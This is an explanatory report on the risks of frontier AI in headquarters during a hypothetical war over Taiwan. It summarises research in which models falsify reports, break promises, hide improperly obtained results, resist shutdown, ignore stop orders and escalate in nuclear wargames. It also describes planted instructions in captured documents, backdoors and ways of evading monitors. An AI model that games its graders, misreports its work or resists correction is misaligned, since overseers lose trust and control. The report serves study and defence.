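A model that seeks a high score and one that serves its users behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught several versions of OpenAI's o3 that the grader rewarded something different from what the people in charge wanted (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The versions came from one training run without safety training.

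When the instructions stated the grader's wishes, models sometimes recognized the setup as a test and gave the answer that would look good. So the researchers trained each version further on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

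In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents described a disagreement between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less between versions, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at learning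 from any document.

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so the 9 percent is the more surprising result. The model could be very honest when honesty seemed to be rewarded. Safety tests usually reward honesty, so a model like this could pass them and then behave differently in a job that seemed to reward something else.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. The size of the effect also varies between models. Redwood Research trained two other models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, cheating raised the average pull toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

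### The same habits in a headquarters

A model in a headquarters normally receives no score and doesn't learn from its work there. But it would keep its habits from training, and it might treat a commander's display of targets found or networks entered as another score. Some of the resulting behavior closely resembles behavior seen in tests, and the rest is only a reasonable guess.

| Possible behavior in a war | Closest evidence | Status |
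|---|---|---|
| Reports a working radar as destroyed | o3 versions falsified regulatory reports; Claude overstated its results in a real hacking campaign | Seen outside military use |
| Hides how it got a result | A Claude Mythos model that had improperly obtained the answers handed in a worse solution, to avoid suspicion | Seen in a test |
| Works around a restriction | o3 versions broke promises; agents in the UK test attacked outsiders | Seen in tests and on real networks |
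| Adds doubtful targets to raise the count | No direct test | Inferred |
| Enters needless networks to raise the count | Agents have entered outside networks, but to finish a task | Partly inferred |

Reading a model's written reasoning would catch only some of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

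The risk would grow if staff retrained a model on their own results during a long blockade. For example, the model might earn a point for each strike it reports as successful. If 70 of 100 strikes destroy the target, 20 miss and 10 leave no usable image, an honest model earns 70 points, while one that reports every strike as a success earns 100. If a drone then inspects a random tenth of the targets, and the model loses 20 points for each false claim it finds, a false claim loses 1.1 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so the model scores higher by reporting honestly.

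A second AI model would be a weaker check than the drone. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalties from an automated monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead confine what a model learns from detected cheating to one set of parameters, which they delete after training. So far they have shown this only with small models and simple monitors.

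### Manipulation by the enemy

The PLA or the US military could also try to cause such failures in the other side's AI. The simplest way is to supply false data, such as decoys, fake ship signals or invented reports. Armies have long done this, but a model may have weaknesses that human analysts don't, and an enemy with access to a similar model can search for them. The enemy could test thousands of versions of a decoy on its own computers and build only the one that worked best.

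An enemy could also plant instructions in material that a model reads. A language model receives both its orders and its documents as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. For example, a captured manifest could contain a line telling any AI that reads it to classify the ship as a hospital vessel. A human analyst would dismiss or report that line, but a model might follow it.

A score-seeking model might be especially easy to mislead. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 followed the grader instead of the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But it suggests that an enemy could redirect some models with a false note about how their work will be graded.

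Stealing a model would help the enemy search for weaknesses, because a stolen copy behaves exactly like the original. The owner might not notice, since the original still works. Tampering is harder but could do more damage. Someone who altered the training data or the finished model could make it behave normally until a particular phrase or image appeared in its input. It is unclear whether any state has done this to a rival's frontier model, but engineers can build models with a hidden purpose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released one so that others could practice finding its hidden purpose. The model exploits flaws in how its grader scores answers and conceals that it does so.

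A military can record a digital fingerprint of a model after testing and check it before each use to detect any later change to the file. This check can't detect tampering from before the tests. Training one model on another's answers creates another route for tampering, because traits can pass between models this way and may change as they do. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a student model could end up favoring a shade of red close to the one its teacher prefers, over the teacher's own shade. An inspector who looked only for the original trait might miss the altered one.

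### One model in ten headquarters

When every headquarters uses the same model, they all share its weaknesses. Suppose ten headquarters each have a 5 percent chance of a serious AI failure on a given day. The average is one failure every two days whether or not the failures share a cause, but many headquarters are much more likely to have failures on the same day if they do.

| How failures arise | At least one fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
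|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| One-fifth from a shared cause | 34% | 1% | 1% |
| All from a shared cause | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If failures are independent, at least one of the ten headquarters has a failure on two days out of five, but another can usually take over. If failures are fully shared, 19 days out of 20 pass without any, which could convince everyone that the model is safe. On the remaining day, all ten fail at once, so none can take over for another. Even in the middle case, where most failures are local, all ten fail together about once every 100 days.

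*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how selection shapes AI agents. In that model, too, all the copies face the same situation, so having more of them doesn't spread the risk. Real headquarters see different data, and an AI model's answers vary somewhat at random, so many errors would stay local. But an enemy with a working decoy would try to use it against every headquarters at once, so that they all made the same error.

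### Approval without understanding

People can lose control of an AI system if officers approve its output without understanding it, even when nobody has tampered with the system and its only goal is to give the right answer. Of the ways to lose control, this one has the strongest evidence, because it requires only automation bias and a pace like that of the Iran campaign. Some approval of this kind is close to certain in a war over Taiwan, but how much is an open question. A headquarters could measure it by inserting known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch, with a block that keeps those entries from ever reaching a weapon.

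A score-seeking model would make matters worse, because an officer's approval is a kind of grade. The model might write the justification most likely to win approval and leave out the doubts that would have made the officer look again. This is an inference from the coding tests, but it is close to what the late o3 did.

### A system nobody can afford to switch off

A commander may know that a model has gone wrong and still be unable to do without it. Palantir claims, for example, that 20 officers now do targeting work that once took 2,000. If the software were turned off and each target again took 20 hours of work, those 20 officers could handle only ten of the day's 1,000 targets. A commander who suspected a fault would have to choose, in the middle of a battle, between trusting the software and giving up 99 percent of the targets.

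Something like this has already happened. American forces used Claude against Iran just after President Trump had banned it, because the Pentagon had six months to replace it. The Pentagon went ahead with the replacement, so the dependence wasn't permanent, but the campaign ended long before the deadline.

This loss of control is less certain than hasty approval. If war began soon, many American officers would still remember how to work without the software. The danger grows with each peacetime year that commands cut staff and stop practicing the older methods. Regular exercises with the models switched off would show how much a headquarters could still do, and learning this in an exercise would be far less harmful than learning it during a landing.

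### A model that resists correction

The most disputed possibility is that a model acts to avoid correction. To do this for long, it would have to recognize that someone meant to stop or retrain it, find a way to prevent that, escape notice, and keep its access to computers. Tests have produced parts of this sequence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in controlled tests, frontier models showed behavior consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that unfinished tasks can lead some frontier models to resist shutdown. None of this shows a model that kept running when its operators were determined to stop it.

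Score-seeking alone would not usually lead to a coordinated revolt. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains that copies of such a model generally share no goal, since each seeks only a high score for its own actions. Many would also be satisfied with something easy to provide. It still describes the risk from later versions far more capable than people as enormous. In a war over Taiwan, a more likely problem is an agent that ignores an order to stop because stopping would leave its task unfinished. Similarly, in replays of the UK test, Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a direct order not to attack.

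Some informed people think anything worse is very unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect that a system will have to work reliably in less critical tasks before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, so dangerous behavior should show up early. This is a good reason for calm in peacetime, but it is weaker in a war because commanders might skip those earlier stages. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low.

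Others think current models are mostly safe but later ones may not be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about the future. OpenAI warns that future models with a better grasp of their own situation might get around oversight inside the organizations that use them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. A headquarters that received each new model within 30 days would therefore have to reassess this risk each time.

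Forbes Australia reported in November 2026, in *'Sock puppets'*, that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano's reason, which is also the one behind the o3 experiments, is that training rewards high scores and models are learning to game the grading. The forecast is about the world in general and doesn't depend on a war. It is hard to compare with Anthropic's "low" because it has no percentage and Anthropic's rating covers a single model.

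The two views differ more about the next few years than about today's models. Based on the tests, brief failures to stop are quite plausible in a 2027 war, but a lasting takeover by a military's own model is unlikely. The second judgment is less certain because models are improving quickly and developers can't yet reliably measure what goals the models have learned.

Dependence would also make a resistant model more dangerous. Staff can cut the power or network connection of a model in their own data center even if it resists, provided the switch doesn't run through software that the model can reach. But they will hesitate if the battle depends on the model, and it wouldn't need to resist shutdown if nobody dared to order one. In a cyber operation, even a prompt shutdown won't stop malicious code that the model has already left on a Chinese port's computers.

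## How AI could escalate the fighting

An AI model could help widen a war even if it never resisted an order. Inadvertent escalation occurs when actions widen or worsen a war without being meant to. In a war over Taiwan, it could mean attacks on Japan, strikes deep inside China or the use of nuclear weapons. The four scenarios below are invented, but they are based on faults seen in tests and earlier wars.

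### A false warning

Suppose that, ten days into a blockade, a model in an American headquarters receives reports that fuel trucks have reached a Chinese missile base and that the base's radios have gone silent. It warns that an attack on Guam is highly likely within six hours. Two of the three reports about the trucks repeat the third, but the model has counted each as separate evidence. The commander sends bombers into the air so that missiles can't destroy them on the ground. Chinese officers see the bombers, conclude that an American attack is coming, and fire first, which makes the warning look correct.

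An officer could stop this sequence of events before the bombers take off by opening the original reports and checking whether they are independent. Once the bombers are in the air, the outcome also depends on the patience of Chinese officers.

The research organization RAND (2020) pointed out that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would therefore not prevent an AI from giving them a false warning. The chatbot error in spring 2026 about a Chinese vessel's cargo may have been an early example of such a warning.

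### A strike on a missile with two roles

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A model that ranks threats to American aircraft carriers could reasonably put a DF-26 unit near the top, and an officer with 45 seconds per target might approve the strike without considering the unit's nuclear role. Beijing would lose part of its nuclear force and could not tell whether the United States had intended that. It might then put its remaining nuclear missiles on alert, which Washington could take as preparation for a nuclear attack. A strike on a radar used to detect both conventional and nuclear attacks could have the same result.

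The officer who approves targets is the best person to stop a strike that might hit nuclear forces. Software could help by flagging every target with a possible nuclear role and sending it to a senior commander. Analysts would need to list these targets in peacetime, and even then a nuclear mobile launcher might look like any other missile truck.

AI could also cause alarm without a strike. Experts convened by RAND warned that faster AI analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). If Beijing believed, rightly or wrongly, that American AI could find its mobile missiles, it might disperse them earlier or even use them.

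### Automated responses that outrun diplomacy

Automated systems could turn a minor incident into American strikes on mainland China within a few minutes, while a call between the American and Chinese governments might take hours to arrange. For example, a Chinese drone might fly too close to a Japanese destroyer, whose defenses automatically shoot it down. PLA software could then classify the destroyer as hostile and launch missiles at it, and an American system linked to the destroyer could fire at the missile battery on the Chinese coast. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars".

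Commanders would have to plan in advance how to break this chain. They could let automatic systems shoot down incoming weapons but require a person's approval before firing at whatever launched them, but the launcher might fire again during the delay. Most of this software would be built for specific tasks, though a frontier model could contribute to the escalation if staff used it to choose the response.

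In a war game run by RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals adversaries send each other, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

### An accident that looks deliberate

An American autonomous weapon could mistake Chinese fishing boats for landing craft and kill their crews. Beijing would see the wreckage but would not have the weapon's logs, which might show that the attack was a mistake. Chinese leaders, unwilling to look weak, might then strike an American base. If Washington had not yet discovered its own error, it could treat the strike as unprovoked and retaliate. A cyber agent that strayed into a hospital's network could lead to the same kind of escalation.

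If an AI weapon causes an accident, American leaders could stop the escalation by admitting the error and grounding the weapon before China retaliates. Beijing might not believe the admission, but it could see that the weapon had stopped flying. This works only if someone notices the accident quickly and has the authority to contact Beijing.

### Models in charge of imaginary countries

Researchers can't safely test these chains in a real crisis, so they have studied how language models act in simulated ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran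 each scenario ten times with each of five models.

All five models escalated at first, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5 chose nuclear weapons about 1.2 times per game, or in 0.21 percent of its actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers had given the countries partly conflicting goals.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B, to see whether ordinary users could restrain it. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in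 national security are premature. But the countries still escalated over the 14 days, and the study did not measure whether they achieved their goals, so a country could have scored well by surrendering at once.

Larger models behaved far more aggressively in a study with a different design. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, truthfully or not. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

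Deadlines seemed to make escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The two sets of games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. An invasion of Taiwan would have deadlines too, such as the end of good weather or the arrival of American reinforcements.

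Payne also built in accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. After one of its own accidents, Claude reasoned that it could provide cover for a deliberate escalation. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars occurred because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice.

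### Single recommendations

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations instead of having them play a game. In 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, the models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but it was almost always a threat. They recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time.

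The gap between this figure and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear use, almost half the games would include nuclear use.

For a headquarters, the benchmark's most worrying result is how often the models changed their answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek, the general-purpose model that PLA units request most often, did this for 42 percent. An officer who asks once would not see the answers change, but asking five times would take only minutes.

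### Experts, students and models

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues designed a game about an accident near the Taiwan Strait and gave it to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three older OpenAI models. In the game, an American carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. The president uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfires and kills militia members, and the team must plan a response.

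The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, 65 percent of the expert teams that had begun with de-escalation took aggressive actions, compared with 73 to 86 percent for the models. The game covers only the American side, so it doesn't show how Beijing would interpret the misfire.

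The experts' rules for the weapon also did not differ significantly with how accurate the briefing said it was or how well trained it said the crew was. The game had only 48 teams, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. But the result is a reason to doubt that poor test results would restrain commanders.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, one about tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. By then, the models agreed with the students on only 16 to 33 percent of choices. Each choice had three to six options, so random guesses would have matched the students' choices about as often.

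### Why the results differ

Instructions can change a model's advice drastically. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country in a game. The country could win by launching nuclear weapons at an opponent unable to retaliate. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but told them nothing about civilians. Five models recommended launching in most runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40 percent of the time when its side was already winning comfortably. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised this to 93 percent, while the rate with an instruction to reason in Japanese was 37 percent. Touchent did not test Chinese.

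The actions available to models also affect whether they escalate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two models could only attack or do nothing, and attacking an opponent who did nothing gave the best result. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. Real governments have more choices. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of crisis questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time.

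Newer models are not necessarily less likely to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. None of these studies covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.

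Finally, human players know that nobody dies in a simulation, but they can still imagine what a real war would do to people they love. A model may treat the crisis as a game to win, especially if the prompt presents it as one. Long simulations also make it hard to find the cause of an escalation. *The Prompt War* (2025) instead varies a few details in a short scenario and tests the model 100 times on each version.

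### What reduced escalation

| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | Elbaum and Panter | Average score fell 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33 |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | Elbaum and Panter | Average score fell 57%, to 2.76 |
| Prompt to balance goals against risks | Elbaum and Panter | Average score fell 28%, to 4.61 |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Elbaum and Panter | Average score fell 8% |
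| Public messages between the two sides | Chupilkin | Games ending in attack fell from 65% to 42.5% |
| Reasoning in Japanese instead of English | Touchent | Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 37% |

A headquarters could adopt the first three changes in an afternoon, but nobody has shown that they work as well on a large model with real intelligence reports. An instruction to de-escalate could also make a model play down a genuine attack, so testers would need to measure missed attacks as well as false alarms.

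### From playing a leader to advising a staff

In the games, a model playing a president reads a few paragraphs about the crisis and usually has the goal of winning, and its choices take effect at once. In a headquarters, it would more often summarize reports or draft options for officers who have other advisers and superiors. Payne's 95 percent therefore doesn't measure how often an American or Chinese staff would use nuclear weapons. The games are better evidence of what a model might leave out. If it never proposes a concession, an officer who chooses from its list of options won't consider one. The benchmark is closer to staff work because its models make recommendations, but it has no human answers to compare them with.

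The effect of bad advice also depends on who receives it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft and then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. They changed them nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. These results are encouraging, though no lives depended on the cadets' answers.

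Ignoring a machine when it is right can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. The crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

### New dangers and old ones

AI could also calm a crisis. A model might detect that three alarming reports came from one source, or that a suspected missile truck was carrying cement. If it did an hour's analysis in five minutes, leaders would have 55 more minutes to think, provided commanders did not use the time to attack sooner.

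*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends mainly on second-strike capabilities, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If Beijing is confident that enough of its missiles would survive, it has little reason to fire on a doubtful warning. The article also predicts that people will become less prone to automation bias as they gain experience with AI.

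An accident would probably be harder to contain during a war over Taiwan, when each side would already expect the other to attack. Leaders would still make the largest decisions, and Washington and Beijing have avoided war after serious accidents before. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. But both accidents happened while the two countries were at peace and had days or weeks to negotiate.

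Most of the danger predates AI, which would mainly leave less time to catch a mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. A language model might have supported his judgment with the fact that ground radar showed nothing, but it might also have produced a convincing explanation for an attack with only five missiles.

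Two dangers are newer. Automated systems on both sides could exchange fire before anyone had decided to widen the war. And if two headquarters used the same model, an officer at one who called the other to check a false warning might be told it was real.

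## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have one agreement meant to keep AI from starting a nuclear war. At a summit in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could keep that promise in a war over Taiwan and still end up in a nuclear exchange because they relied on a model.

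### One sentence in two versions

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and did not sign a joint text. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed" the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they "stressed" the same need.

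The two accounts differ more in the surrounding text. The White House added that both leaders wanted to address AI's risks, improve its safety and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account leaves out all three points and mentions only international cooperation and AI "for good". Beijing may have objected to them or thought them unimportant. Either way, American officials who wanted to hold China to prudence in military AI could cite only an American document.

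Both versions place the nuclear sentence in a passage about AI, but the sentence itself doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the meaning explicit with the phrase "human control, instead of AI". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

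The statement is political and creates no legal obligation. It doesn't define "human control" or "decision", and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It is also narrower than an earlier US pledge. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and in 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match them. In Lima, China agreed only to human control of the decision, without the word "informing", which would have covered most of what a frontier model is likely to do.

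### What the pledge leaves out

| Step | What AI might do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Report that crews are preparing or firing missiles | No |
| Intelligence | Judge what the enemy intends | No |
| Planning | Draft and rank a leader's options | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Communications | Carry or authenticate a launch order | Unclear |
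| Conventional or cyber attack | Find nuclear missiles, or break into the networks that command them | No |

American and Chinese security experts have worried particularly about the last row. They warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A cyber agent that strayed into such a network would not break the Lima pledge, because nobody would have used a nuclear weapon.

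The first three rows matter as much. Suppose that in the third week of a war over Taiwan, a model in an American warning center reports with 95 percent confidence that a Chinese unit is preparing to fire nuclear missiles at Guam within 15 minutes. It drafts three options for the president: destroy the launchers with conventional missiles, destroy them with nuclear weapons, or wait. The president reads a one-page summary and asks whether any of the officers on the call disagree. None of them objects, because none has had time to look at the images.

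The United States keeps its pledge whatever the president orders, because a person has made the decision. The pledge doesn't apply to the conventional strike, although China would lose nuclear missiles. But the model raised the alarm, set the deadline and wrote the list of options. It might have left out a fourth option, such as calling Beijing while moving aircraft away from Guam.

The president could also misread the model's confidence. Suppose the model detects 95 percent of real launch preparations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the days without one. If China prepares a launch on one day in 1,000, then 100,000 days would bring 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. If the war raised the rate to one day in 20, about 83 percent would be real. The president therefore needs to know how likely an attack was before the alarm. That likelihood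 depends on Xi's intentions, and there are no past nuclear wars from which a model could have learned to estimate it.

The usual protection against a false warning is a second, independent source. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the radar and satellite sites and found no sign of an attack. A model that combined all the sensor data into a single summary could weaken this protection, unless officers kept direct access to the sensors and practiced using it.

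AI could strengthen the protection too. A second model that saw only raw radar data could look for an innocent explanation within seconds, leaving the president more of the 15 minutes to think. The president could also wait to see whether satellites detected a launch, but that would mean giving up the chance to destroy the missiles on the ground, which is why such an early warning is so tempting to act on.

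### Rules at home

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Pentagon committed to keeping a human in the loop for the critical steps that inform and carry out the president's decision. That commitment would cover the warning about Guam, but an officer might satisfy it by approving the model's report in 30 seconds.

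In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act deliberately to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The statement has no penalty, and it applies more clearly to carrying out an order than to the intelligence behind it.

A framework issued under the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also directly banned agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from those same critical steps. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier one, so the ban probably lapsed, unless the administration has kept an equivalent in an unpublished document. The rescission by itself did not end the American commitment, because the 2022 policy and the act don't depend on the 2024 memorandum. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defense act would go further than any of these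 by forbidding the Pentagon in law to let AI decide on a nuclear launch.

China has published no comparable rule, so the best evidence is how it handles its weapons. Since its first nuclear test, in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Both policies gave its leaders time to question a warning. The Pentagon believes China is now building the ability to launch on warning, which means firing before an enemy's missiles land. A Chinese leader would then have to decide within minutes whether to launch, relying on a warning system that is a natural place to use AI.

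The purges of PLA generals have made this more worrying. Xi would plainly have control of China's nuclear weapons, but few experienced officers are left to point out when a model's warning looks wrong.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi appear to have neither repeated nor withdrawn the Lima sentence. Their October 2025 meeting in South Korea was mostly about trade. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) interprets that phrase as referring to politics and economics as much as to the military balance, though it sounds like nuclear policy.

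Trump and Xi went further on AI in Washington that September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi said AI development should always be "under human control". The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

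Trump and Xi may have made a broader promise in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, it would be the two countries' second joint commitment on military AI and the first to cover conventional war, including an invasion of Taiwan.

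But as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it would work. Bessent said no major operation should begin "without a human being involved", which is a weaker condition than human control. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour is involved, and so is one who launches a swarm and then loses contact with it. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

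The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on January 3, 2022, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Russia has done much of what the sentence was meant to discourage, though it has not literally violated it, because it has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

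### Whether it would hold in a war

A major advantage of the Lima pledge is that leaders already want to keep it. Xi has removed generals he didn't trust and is very unlikely to give software the power to start a nuclear war. American presidents have guarded their sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons for 80 years. The pledge therefore needs little enforcement, but it may also change little.

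The most serious threat to the pledge is fear of a disabling first strike. If Chinese leaders thought that American missiles could kill them or cut their communications before they could respond, they might arrange for retaliation without them. They could let lower-ranking officers launch on their own authority, which would be dangerous but would keep the pledge of human control. Only a system that launched by itself would break it. Soviet leaders had the same fear in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if they died. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to officers in a bunker.

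Neither side could check whether the other was keeping its word. Even an American inspector who got into a Chinese command post and saw an officer at every desk might not know what the software would do if the officers stopped responding. A later update could also change the software's behavior. Suspicion could do harm even if both sides were honest, because a government that believed the other's missiles might launch automatically would have a reason to keep its own on higher alert.

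A Cold War agreement that was stronger on paper than the Biden–Xi statement did not make the United States consult the Soviet Union before raising its nuclear alert level. In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which was binding and required urgent consultations whenever there seemed to be a risk of nuclear conflict. Four months later, during the Arab–Israeli war, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region alone. That night, while Nixon was reportedly asleep, senior American officials raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces, and only then replied to Brezhnev. The agreement gave them something to cite in that reply. Moscow did not respond with an alert of its own, and the crisis eased the next day.

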